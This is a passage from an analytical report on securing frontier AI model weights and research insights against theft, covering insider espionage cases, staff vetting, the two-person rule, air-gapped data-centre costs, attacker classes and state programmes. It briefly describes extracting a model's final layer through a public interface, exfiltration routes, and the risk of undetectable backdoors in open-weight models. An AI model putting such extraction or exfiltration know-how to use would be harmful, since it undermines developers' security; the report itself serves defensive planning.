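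In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Both sides are appealing. The government wants the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

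Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, the case is more worrying for AI developers, because an amateur went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with far more security staff than most. The engineer also pitched a rival start-up in public, which a trained agent would probably have avoided.

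An air gap would have blocked Ding's uploads and forced him to smuggle out a drive or paper. It would have done much less to stop Fuchs, who understood the bomb well enough to explain it. A third case shows that smuggling a drive can work. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) states that Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025. According to court documents, he copied them from the company's secure networks onto a portable hard drive. As a senior manager, he already had access that an outside attacker would have struggled to get.

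### Five staff levels and the two-person rule

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels by how close their work brings them to protected models and critical systems. At the lowest level, an employee passes baseline checks and signs an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the two highest levels, investigators interview the candidate and people who know the candidate, and verify what they say.

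Monitoring also increases with each level. At the bottom two levels, the company periodically repeats criminal record checks and audits accounts. At the top, it closely watches how custodians use the most restricted systems and can limit what they do after they leave. An insider threat team combines information from security, legal and personnel staff, since some insider crimes follow visible signs such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. If warning signs accumulate, the company suspends the person's access.

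Dual authorisation does for commands what the two-person rule does for Red Zones. The computer runs a sensitive operation on the weights or their keys only if at least two people have approved it.

One way to enforce this is to split a key so that neither person knows all of it. Suppose the key is 481. The system gives the first custodian a random number, 729, and the second 762. Adding the two digit by digit and dropping any tens gives 481. Each number is useless on its own, because the missing one could turn it into any three-digit key. A real site would split a much longer key and would probably let any two of several custodians act, in case one is ill.

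These rules force a spy service to recruit two people instead of one. NIST also suggests rotating the pairs. If two of a site's 20 custodians were spies and the site paired people at random, the spies would be paired with each other once in 190 pairings on average. At two pairings a day, that would happen about every three months. Rotation therefore gives monitoring more time to work, but can't protect a site indefinitely.

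A well-meaning colleague can also defeat the rules. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was at work. Google compared badge records with staff login locations, but false scans make that check unreliable. Someone who does a colleague that kind of favour might also approve a command without reading it, especially after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

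### What a private employer can't check

Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. The law and a lack of access to secret files limit how close a company can get. In the United States, the main differences are these:

| Check | Private employer | Government clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | Federal law forbids it for most employers | Some agencies require it |
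| Criminal record | Needs written consent if an outside firm does the check; some states restrict what employers may consider | Covers arrests and even some sealed records |
| Nationality and foreign relatives | Rejecting someone on these grounds may be illegal discrimination | A routine and important part of the investigation |
| Mental health | No medical questions before a job offer, and limits afterwards | Investigators may ask about conditions that affect judgement |
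| Intelligence files | No access | Investigators can search them |
| False answers | The company can dismiss the employee | Lying is a federal crime |

A company's most important disadvantage in vetting staff may be that it can't see intelligence files. If the FBI already suspects that a candidate works for a foreign intelligence service, a government investigator may find out, but a company could hire the same person after a clean background check.

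A company needs a government agency to sponsor security clearances for its staff, usually for a classified contract. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is enough for SL5. They suggest developers may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers.

Government vetting has missed spies too. Fuchs had a clearance. Aldrich Ames passed two lie detector tests during the nine years he sold CIA secrets to Moscow. Robert Hanssen spied inside the FBI on and off for more than 20 years. A government would probably screen out more bad candidates than a company could, but its checks can miss a careful spy or someone who turns after being hired. The two-person rule is therefore still necessary, and Thiergart and colleagues consider it particularly important because private vetting is limited.

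### How many people need the weights?

RAND's 2024 study reports disagreement over whether a developer could cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. If everyone with access has the same independent chance of working for a foreign service, a smaller group is less likely to include such a person. At a hypothetical 1% chance per person, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one, a group of 100 has a 63% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

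The objection is that many people need access to the model to do their jobs. Engineers repair failed training runs, researchers study the model's internal calculations, and others fine-tune and test it. Custodians add to the number. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which requires more than eight people at 40 hours each, or about ten once holidays and illness are included. A site with several Weight Enclaves could need a few dozen custodians in addition to the people who work on the model.

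Much of the disagreement disappears if "access" means being able to copy the weights. Most researchers need to use the weights but do not need to handle the file. They can work through a restricted interface that accepts only certain requests. A tester might send the model questions and receive answers, and a researcher could submit data for fine-tuning and receive test scores. In a company of 1,000 people, perhaps 20 could handle the file, 200 could run approved operations on it, and the rest could only chat with the model.

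The protection depends on what the interface allows. If one command returned any single layer of the model, an employee could request every layer in turn and rebuild the whole model. Less obvious features can also leak parts of a model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using features of the public interface that let users influence and read word probabilities. One layer is a small part of a model, but OpenAI had not meant to reveal it.

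A restricted interface could therefore satisfy both sides on routine work. Engineers diagnosing unfamiliar faults in failed training runs are the hardest to accommodate, because nobody can list in advance which operations they will need. The company would have to clear a few of them as custodians or accept slower repairs.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

None of these measures stops a researcher from remembering an idea. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's method from weights to algorithmic insights. They identified 44 ways to obtain insights and proposed five insight security levels (ISLs), one for each of the five attacker classes, to supplement the protection of the weights.

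The same insight often exists in several forms, so an attacker can get it by stealing a file, photographing a screen or starting a friendly conversation. A small team can keep some ideas to itself, but engineers have to know many others to put them into practice.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is short enough to reveal in a conversation at a party. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal but may be worth less to a rival that already has its own.

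Outsiders can also work out some insights from a finished product. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a competitive one four months later. An isolated site that never released its best model would give rivals less to observe, which is one way an air gap does protect ideas.

Some secrets also lose their value quickly because someone else makes the same discovery, so a developer might reasonably spend little on protecting a trick that rivals are likely to find within weeks. But a large collection of insights can be worth a lot. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a rival 16 months behind could cut its computing needs to a quarter by obtaining all the leader's methods.

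| Insight level | Main measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security, established company practices and need-to-know access | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of secrets, separate compartments, an insider threat programme, divided networks and supplier checks | Noticeable, but still possible in a recognisable company |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated, shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, compartmentalised suppliers, and limits on remote work, travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole organisation works |

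The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only part of the knowledge. Suppose a recipe has five parts and 100 people work on it. If everyone knows the whole recipe, a spy service needs to recruit only one of them. If they are split into five separate teams that each know one part, the service has to recruit someone from every team, or one of the few people who put the parts together. Those few become the best targets, so they need the strictest vetting.

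Groves wanted this system at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer's objection to it still applies. Researchers in separate compartments may repeat each other's failures or miss a useful combination of ideas. That loss would add to any delay from the air gap itself, and a developer would struggle to measure the loss because nobody knows which discoveries the staff would otherwise have made.

At ISL4 and ISL5, staff would work in isolated facilities and lose much of their freedom to travel, work from home and talk to other researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to harm productivity more than restrictions protecting model weights would, because they have to cover conversations and documents as well as one set of files. They also think a developer may need government help, and warn that some measures could take years to prepare.

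The levels rest partly on the judgement of 20 experts, and no organisation appears to have tested the top two at an AI company. The experts rated many routes through people as highly feasible for even the weakest attackers, since even a hobbyist can overhear a conversation. That finding is plausible without elaborate testing, but it is much less certain how much the top levels would reduce the danger.

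### Who would still take the job?

Strict vetting would seriously hamper AI development because so many researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top-tier researchers at American institutions, about 63% had taken their first degree outside the United States, including 38% in China.

The country of a first degree only roughly indicates where someone was born, and many of these researchers have since become American citizens. But a US clearance generally requires citizenship. If half of those who first studied abroad were not citizens, a citizens-only project would lose nearly a third of the talent. Many of the other half would have relatives in China or other foreign countries, which could delay or prevent their clearance.

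American law generally forbids a private company to reject people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company may therefore be unable to exclude foreign staff or to vet them as thoroughly as a government would. A state can do both, but it would lose researchers who might be hard to replace.

Nationality is also a crude way to find spies. Los Alamos depended on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and banning them to keep out Fuchs would have badly damaged the project. The ban would also have missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were born in New York and passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Checks on an individual's debts, contacts and behaviour are more useful, though they take longer.

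Limits on publication would put off other candidates, because researchers build their reputations on papers and conference talks. Someone who spent five years in a secret programme might have nothing to show the next employer. The loss would be smaller at companies that already publish less. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for papers it considered strategic, and that some staff worried about their careers. A developer could reduce this effect by releasing older work, or by letting staff publish safety research that revealed little about how to build a better model.

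High pay and the chance to work on the best model would still attract many people. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars and hired researchers while revealing almost nothing about its work, and it reportedly asks visiting candidates to lock away their phones. But its staff is small and chose secrecy from the start. An established developer would have to impose the rules on hundreds of people who joined under different conditions.

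Researchers who disliked the rules could leave, and rivals would be eager to hire them. In mid-2025, Meta recruited more than a dozen researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, offering some of them very large pay packages. California, where many AI researchers work, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Confidentiality agreements still apply there, but a company can rarely prove that a former employee used a remembered idea. A developer that introduces strict rules too abruptly may lose insights to competitors through resignations faster than it would have lost them to spies.

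## Could a mid-sized company afford and run such a site?

A mid-sized company near the top of the size range could afford an air-gapped site with a few thousand accelerators. With 4,096 of them, the computing would cost roughly $55 million to $85 million a year, and isolation would add $19 million to $56 million. The site could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but this is well short of today's frontier. It could keep out criminals and many ordinary state operations, though the most capable states could probably still get in.

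### A budget for 4,096 accelerators

The example uses Nvidia's H200, a slightly older accelerator with well-documented prices. Most companies buy it in servers of eight, so the fleet needs 512 servers. Pow's *How Much Does Nvidia H200 Cost?*, a price guide updated in November 2026, puts each server at about $318,000 to $420,000 and cites a hosting plan that reserves 11.34 kW for each one. All 512 would need 5.8 MW, or about 6 MW with an allowance for storage and network equipment.

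ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that American data centres cost $8 million to $12 million per megawatt to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher figure of about $14 million per megawatt for everything except the computing hardware.

Secure construction costs extra. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that it often exceeds $500. The price depends partly on each project's requirements. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* lists protection against emanations and rules that restrict the work to US citizens as factors that raise it. The example assumes 10,000 square feet for the data hall and 30,000 for staging rooms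 and offices for 200 people.

Prices for racks with the SL5 draft's 100-decibel shielding are hard to find, so the table uses an assumed range, as it does for pay. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, so 20 to 30 guards could cover four to six posts. The other security staff include custodians, software reviewers, couriers and investigators who vet employees. Yearly costs in the table include 24% of the price of equipment and 13% of the price of buildings, the rates Epoch AI uses to cover wear and financing.

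| Item | Basis | Purchase, $ million | Per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 512 at $318,000–$420,000 | 163–215 | 39–52 |
| Network and storage | Assumed 10–20% of server cost | 16–43 | 4–10 |
| Ordinary building, power and cooling | 6 MW at $8–14 million | 48–84 | 6–11 |
| Electricity, maintenance, technicians | Partly assumed | – | 6–12 |
| **Computing** | | **227–342** | **55–85** |
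| SCIF-grade construction | 40,000 sq ft at $350–$1,000 | 14–40 | 2–5 |
| Shielded racks | 130 at an assumed $50,000–$150,000 | 7–20 | 2–5 |
| Spare and duplicate systems | Assumed 5–10% of hardware, plus $5–10 million | 14–36 | 3–9 |
| Guards | 20–30 at an assumed $100,000–$150,000 | – | 2–5 |
| Security staff | 40–80 at an assumed $250,000–$400,000 | – | 10–32 |
| **Isolation** | | **35–96** | **19–56** |
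| **Total** | | **262–438** | **74–141** |

Recent purchases suggest the hardware figures are realistic. With networking and storage, the table's hardware costs about $44,000 to $63,000 per accelerator. The Energy Mag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025) reports that IREN, a cloud company, ordered 4,200 newer B200 chips for about $46,000 each. IREN (2026) later expected to spend about $3.5 billion on more than 50,000 B300s and everything needed to install them, or about $70,000 each. The yearly total can be checked against an earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, which estimated $10.8 million per megawatt per year for a 100 MW site with Nvidia's H100 servers. At that rate, 6 MW would cost $65 million a year.

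Rising chip prices could add as much to the budget as the SCIF-grade construction. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's largest customers will face that increase from early 2027 because of memory prices. A 15% increase on 512 servers would add $24 million to $32 million, compared with $14 million to $40 million for the construction.

Staff pay makes up about two-thirds of the yearly cost of isolation. A site with ten times as many accelerators would need a larger hall and more shielded racks, but far fewer than ten times as many guards or investigators. Isolation therefore costs a large developer less per chip than a mid-sized company, which spreads the cost of a fixed security team over only 4,096 chips.

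The table leaves out the cost of researchers. If 200 of them cost $500,000 a year each, that adds $100 million a year. A 17% research slowdown, as in the earlier example, would waste $26 million to $31 million of chip time and salaries.

The company should also order the chips last, so that they don't lose value while the building is being finished. Supermicro quotes delivery of this type of server in eight to ten weeks, whereas Area Development writes that government accreditation of a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months and could take twice as long under the rules introduced in 2025. A company that certifies its own building could avoid that wait, but it would still have to build and test the shielded rooms. At the table's rates, chips that arrived a year before the building was ready would lose $43 million to $62 million of their value in storage.

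### The revenue an isolated company gives up

The biggest cost of isolation may be the revenue the company could have earned by renting out its chips, which the table doesn't include. IREN forecasts that its fleet of 150,000 accelerators will support more than $3.7 billion of yearly revenue, or about $25,000 per chip, though most of those chips are newer than the H200. But at the median H200 rental price of $4.49 an hour that Pow reports, a fleet of 4,096 that customers used 60% of the time would also earn about $97 million a year.

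An isolated company loses only part of this, because chips earn nothing while they are used for research at an ordinary developer either. It loses the option of using them to serve paying customers when a training run ends. If it would otherwise have served customers half the time, the loss is about $50 million a year, close to the highest estimate for the cost of isolation itself. Selling access to a good model should bring in more than renting out bare chips, so the true loss could be larger.

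The company could keep some customers by serving an older model from ordinary rented servers. Renting a thousand H200s would cost about $39 million to $60 million a year at current cloud prices, and the older model would have to earn that back while competing with better models from larger rivals. The company could also earn income by installing the model on customers' own closed networks, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. But every installation is another copy to protect, and RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers could reach a model's weights.

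With no customers, the company would spend about $174 million to $241 million a year on the site and its researchers. An investment of $1 billion would last four to six years, about the life of one generation of chips.

### What the site could train

An H200 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. In 90 days, the fleet would perform

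4,096 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The table shows how long the same fleet would need for the final training runs of four models. The compute estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, and the GPT-5 figure is the one Rahman quotes. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion weights active for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its compute total is based on the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each training token.

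| Model | Release | Operations | Time on 4,096 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 23 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | nearly 10 years |

Training Grok 4 thus took about 40 times as much computation as the site could do in 90 days. This comparison may exaggerate the gap to the 2025 frontier, since GPT-5 came out a month later and apparently used only an eighth as much. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, but the gap has probably grown, because the largest tracked AI site now has several hundred times the computing power of this site's fleet.

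A company at the top of the mid-sized range could buy more computing power. If it spent half its budget, $500 million a year, on computing, it could run about 33,000 to 41,000 H200s, based on the $8.5 million to $10.8 million per megawatt in Epoch AI's current and earlier cost models. In a 90-day training run, they could perform a fifth to a quarter of the computation estimated for Grok 4. The other half of the budget would have to cover researchers, security and everything else.

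### Could better methods or open models close the distance?

If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a 40-fold gap would close in about three and a half years. The company could then match Grok 4 with a 90-day run in early 2029. By then, the leaders would have used the same improvements on far more chips, so the company would still be behind them.

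The company also can't count on getting the improvements. It could carry published papers across the air gap, but the leading developers keep many of their best methods secret, and the company's own researchers would have only 4,096 chips for experiments. A breakthrough that rivals didn't have would change this calculation and may be the best reason for a company of this size to build such a site, though it is hard to include in a business plan.

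Starting from an open-weight model is faster. The company could download the best one available, carry it in on a few disks and use its computing power for further training. This would avoid the great expense of the original training run, and the company could specialise the model for its own research. How close it came to the frontier would depend on what other developers chose to publish. An open model might also contain a backdoor that no available test would find.

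Starting from a public model makes theft easier too, because a spy can download the original and needs to steal only what the company changed. Developers often save memory by training a small add-on instead of altering every weight. If the add-on were 1% of the size of a 2 TB model, it would take up 20 GB, and a spy could send it out in 12 days under RAND's limit of 50 GB a month for an isolated network. The full model would take more than three years. A company that builds on open weights therefore needs either a much lower output limit or a training method that changes the whole model.

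### A cage, a rented cloud or a vault for the weights

Some companies could get much of the benefit without their own building. The simplest option is a locked cage in a shared data centre. Pow's example uses a rate of $260 per kilowatt a month, including power. At that rate, hosting the 512 servers would cost about $18 million a year, and the company wouldn't have to spend $48 million to $84 million on a building.

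A company can air-gap a cage by connecting no outside cable to it. But other tenants may rent space a few metres away, within range of some of the demonstrated covert channels, and the landlord's technicians control the power and cooling. Adding SCIF-grade walls would need the landlord's cooperation. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, expect the 2025 changes to the SCIF rules, the largest in 15 years, to affect landlords and developers substantially. Without such walls, a cage is a reasonable defence against criminals but a poor one against a state.

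Researchers might work in rented secure offices instead. Bisnow describes a small but growing business in shared SCIF space for government contractors, including a coworking company with sites near Washington and in Colorado. These rooms could hold a team of researchers but not 6 MW of servers, so the team would need a courier or an encrypted line to the data hall.

A company using a disconnected cloud would not need to own chips. Providers don't seem to publish prices for these clouds, so ordinary cloud prices are the best available lower bound. At the $4.49 to $6.87 per chip-hour in Pow's guide, a 90-day run on 4,096 H200s would cost $40 million to $61 million. Renting all year would cost $161 million to $246 million, at least twice the cost of owning. Rental therefore suits a company that needs one big run a year and can tolerate rising prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher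 Overnight* reports, citing an investment firm's figures, that H200 rental prices rose 160% over 2026.

The provider's staff would also become insiders whom the company hadn't chosen and couldn't vet. The known disconnected clouds mainly serve defence and intelligence agencies, so a private company might need a government contract to rent one.

The cheapest choice is to isolate only the finished weights. A vault of 1,000 square feet would cost $350,000 to $1 million at average SCIF prices, though Adamo Security warns that smaller rooms cost more per square foot. Two servers would add less than $1 million. The vault protects only the weights stored in it, and a model spends little of its useful life in storage. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that checkpoints, the copies that engineers save so they can restart a failed run, are also portable copies of the model. A run that saved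 one every three hours would produce 720 in 90 days, all of them outside the vault.

A better compromise for most mid-sized companies would be to isolate the whole data hall and leave the offices on an ordinary network. Researchers would carry code in and small results out. The company would need only a quarter of the secure floor space, which would save $10 million to $30 million, and the weights would stay behind the air gap from the first day of training. The company's methods would be about as exposed as they are now, but a company that builds on published methods may not mind, since it has fewer secret methods to lose.

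### What the company can't buy

The clearest example is security clearances, which a company can't get for its staff without a government sponsor. For a few hundred people, it can afford the private substitute that Thiergart and colleagues propose, which starts with a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The company then repeats its checks every 13 months for the most sensitive posts and every 18 months for the least sensitive.

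The same problem affects warnings. The FBI sometimes briefs companies that foreign spies are targeting, but a company can't order these briefings, and it may have nobody with the clearance to hear the details. A recruiter already known to an intelligence agency could spend a year getting to know one of the custodians before anyone at the company had heard of him.

Government-grade encryptors matter less in this example because the company needs them mainly for long lines between sites. It can avoid those lines by keeping the accelerators and the protected workstations in one place, and being able to do so is one of the few advantages of being small.

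Armed response is harder to replace. Private guards can reach a door within the five minutes that the SL5 draft allows, and they can stop a burglar. But RAND's list of routes to the weights also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, and guards could only delay those until the police or army arrived. American nuclear power plants show that private companies can maintain serious armed forces, but a federal law that doesn't cover AI companies lets the plants' guards apply for weapons that state law might otherwise forbid.

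A government contract could provide several of these services at once, and some revenue. Bisnow reports that contractors usually wait for a signed contract before building a SCIF, because agencies' requirements differ. A company that built one before finding a sponsor might have to rebuild it. The company would also have to trust its sponsor, and RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

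### Which attackers the site would stop

The company would spend $19 million to $56 million a year on isolation, which is more than the $10 million budget of a single ordinary state operation (OC4) but a small fraction of the $1 billion budget of a top-priority one (OC5). This rough comparison overstates the defender's strength, because the defender has to cover every route while the attacker needs only one.

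| Attacker | Most promising way in | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2: amateurs and lone professionals | An infected cable or drive that an employee brings inside | The site should stop nearly all of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled employee, or an infected drive | The site should stop most of them if staff follow the rules |
| OC4: ordinary state operations | Two corrupt insiders, or a supplier | Weights have a fair chance of staying safe, methods a poor one |
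| OC5: top-priority operations of leading states | Several routes at once, over years | The site would probably fail |

The gain against criminals is large and fairly certain, because most of them attack over the internet from countries where the victim's police can't reach them. But cheap attacks can still work on a careless company. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, so even protection against criminals depends on controlling what staff plug in.

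Security Level 3 (SL3) is therefore a realistic target for the whole company. The company could also aim for SL4 for the weights alone, using the air gap, an output limit and the two-person rule, but this would take several years and might not succeed. It would also have to deal with eight kinds of attack that RAND identifies as probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The company's people are the weakest part of its defences. An OC4 operation could offer two custodians $2 million each and still have $6 million left. But any custodian who refused might report the offer, and that risk of exposure may be the company's best protection.

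The company would lack the staff and information to defend itself against OC5. Its 60 to 110 guards and security specialists would face the equivalent of 1,000 people. Those people could spend years placing someone in the company, tampering with its chips on the way to the site, or putting pressure on its owners, and the company might never find out. Even a poor country can pay for a serious effort. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

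A mid-sized company may escape such an attack because its model isn't worth one. Even the leading states run few OC5 operations, and an intelligence service that wanted frontier weights would look first at developers with a hundred times as many chips. If the company's researchers found a method that put it ahead, the company would lose this protection as soon as a foreign service heard about it, and building the necessary defences would take years.

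## Could a state isolate an AGI programme, and would that protect it from rivals?

A large state could isolate an AGI programme if it started several years in advance. The United States and China both have the money, land and electricity for a gigawatt site, while a country that imports its chips would also need a supplier's permission. Isolation would make theft and hacking much harder, but it would give almost no protection against a drone attack, and a site this large would be very hard to hide from rivals.

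### What three kinds of state could provide

In the table, a middle power means a country such as the United Kingdom or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has to import its accelerators.

| | United States | China | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A gigawatt site would cost about 7% of one year's defence budget | The state and its largest companies could pay for several sites | Possible for a Gulf wealth fund, a heavy burden for most |
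| Power | Ample in total, but grid connections can take years | The world's largest supply, and growing fast | One gigawatt is about 3% of average British demand |
| Chips | The best designs, made mostly in Taiwan | Weaker domestic chips and restricted imports | Depends on export licences |
| Cleared staff | About four million people hold clearances, but few are AI researchers | The state can vet researchers and restrict their travel | A small pool, and many specialists move abroad |
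| Secure sites | Nuclear weapons sites and military bases | Military land and remote western regions | Few, often close to cities or borders |
| Legal authority | Strong over its own land and contractors, weaker over private researchers | Can order companies and citizens to help | Strong at home, but the chip supplier can set conditions |

The main American weakness is a lack of legal authority. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. No such law covers AI. The government could hire researchers and give them security clearances, or make secrecy a condition of a contract, but it can't easily stop other researchers from publishing or joining a rival.

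China's government has much more control over its people. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and in early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. China's main weakness is its chips, which are less efficient than American ones, but it has more spare electricity to run them.

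A middle power can struggle to build even a modest site. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its Stargate UK project in April, citing high electricity prices and uncertain regulation. The project was to grow from 8,000 accelerators to 31,000, which would have used less than 50 megawatts.

A Gulf state has cheaper energy and more money to invest, but it depends just as much on imported chips. The supplier might also want proof that the chips had stayed where it sent them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would have required exported chips to verify their location. But a chip behind an air gap can't answer a remote query, so the buyer would have to admit inspectors or negotiate an exemption.

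### What governments have started

The US Department of Energy is offering companies land at its old nuclear sites. The largest project described so far is at Paducah in Kentucky, where the government enriched uranium until 2013. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that in July the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt AI data centre there. NextEra Energy will add 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and a large battery system. The department announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March.

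A third project, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, is less advanced. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the contractor Amentum won only the right to negotiate a lease. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of generation on site, first from gas and later from nuclear power. The project still needs permits as well as safety and security reviews.

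None of these announcements describes an isolated site or a government AGI programme. In July, Brookfield was still discussing the Paducah space with commercial customers. The land would suit a later secure site in some ways, because it is large, remote and under federal control. But an ordinary commercial data centre there would have the same unshielded halls and outside connections as one anywhere else.

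The US Army's latest plans come closer to what an isolated programme would need. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes a request for proposals issued on 19 November. For any data centre, the Army's first preference is a secure facility that can handle classified work. Developers must be American-owned, finance the whole project and find their own customers, because the Army does not promise to buy any computing. Proposals are due on 18 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the Army had not chosen a developer and nothing had been built. Similar requests in 2025 had mixed results, partly because developers were wary of federal leasing rules and base security.

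The US also had no finished standard for high-security AI data centres yet, only NIST's partial draft. So a developer building a secure site on an Army base would have had to work out many of the requirements with the government during the project.

### Nevo's proposal for a national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, has proposed a larger government effort. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, he calls for a two-to-three-year national sprint toward SL5, led from the White House. He argues that companies will not do this alone, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

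The sprint covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and day-to-day security operations. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite and verify software. Other agencies would map the chip supply chain, share anti-tampering protections that the government has kept to itself, and help companies vet their staff. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, using real zero-days and physical break-ins.

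Nevo would build the secure data centre in three steps:

1. The government studies whether an SL5 site is feasible, including whether it could convert an existing facility.
2. The Defense or Energy Department builds small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.
3. The government and companies build full-scale SL5 sites, which the government owns and a public-private partnership operates, as at the national laboratories.

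He puts the third step at "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no breakdown. At current prices, that would buy about one gigawatt of capacity, so the sum looks plausible for a single training site but too small for several. The first two steps are much cheaper and would settle untested questions, such as whether engineers can repair a shielded hall quickly enough. The government does not appear to have publicly announced that it has adopted the whole sprint.

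### What is known about China

Much less is publicly known about China's arrangements. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in about three dozen data centres, mostly in the country's western deserts. Its reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, but could not find out how the companies would get chips that American rules barred them from buying. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would use roughly 160 megawatts.

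Companies had described these commercial plans in public documents. There seems to be no public evidence of an air-gapped Chinese site for frontier training, but the government could put one on military land without publishing a tender. Outside analysts would then have to rely on imagery and leaks.

### Sites placed abroad

American developers may place some of their largest sites in other countries, because power and permits are often easier to get there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies four risks: theft or covert tampering, the host country's laws, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. It adds that the risks depend on the host, the operator and what the site is used for. Serving customers from a foreign site exposes less than training the next model there.

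An air gap would stop a hacker from reaching the machines over the internet, but the host government could still demand entry under its own law or cut off the power during a dispute. Moving a gigawatt site out of the country would take years, so the developer would have little choice but to negotiate.

Construction abroad is risky too. When the United States built a new embassy in Moscow in the 1980s, Soviet workers hid listening devices in its structure. The United States stopped the work in 1985 and later replaced the upper floors. The building did not open until 2000. An AI site has far more cables, pipes and machinery in which to hide something. A government that wanted an SL5 training site would have good reason to build it at home.

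### What an isolated gigawatt site would cost

Brookfield expects to spend $100 billion at Paducah, about 30% of it on the data centre building and power equipment and the rest on servers, chips and other computing hardware. The total works out at about $56 billion per gigawatt, within the range of $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in August 2025.

The table adds the cost of isolation, using the same unit prices as the mid-sized company's budget. It assumes 2 million square feet of secure space and newer racks that draw about 130 kilowatts each.

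| Item | Basis | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | 30% of the Paducah budget, per gigawatt | 17 |
| Computing hardware | 70% of the Paducah budget, per gigawatt | 39 |
| **Ordinary site** | | **56** |
| SCIF-grade construction | 2 million sq ft at $350–$1,000 | 0.7–2.0 |
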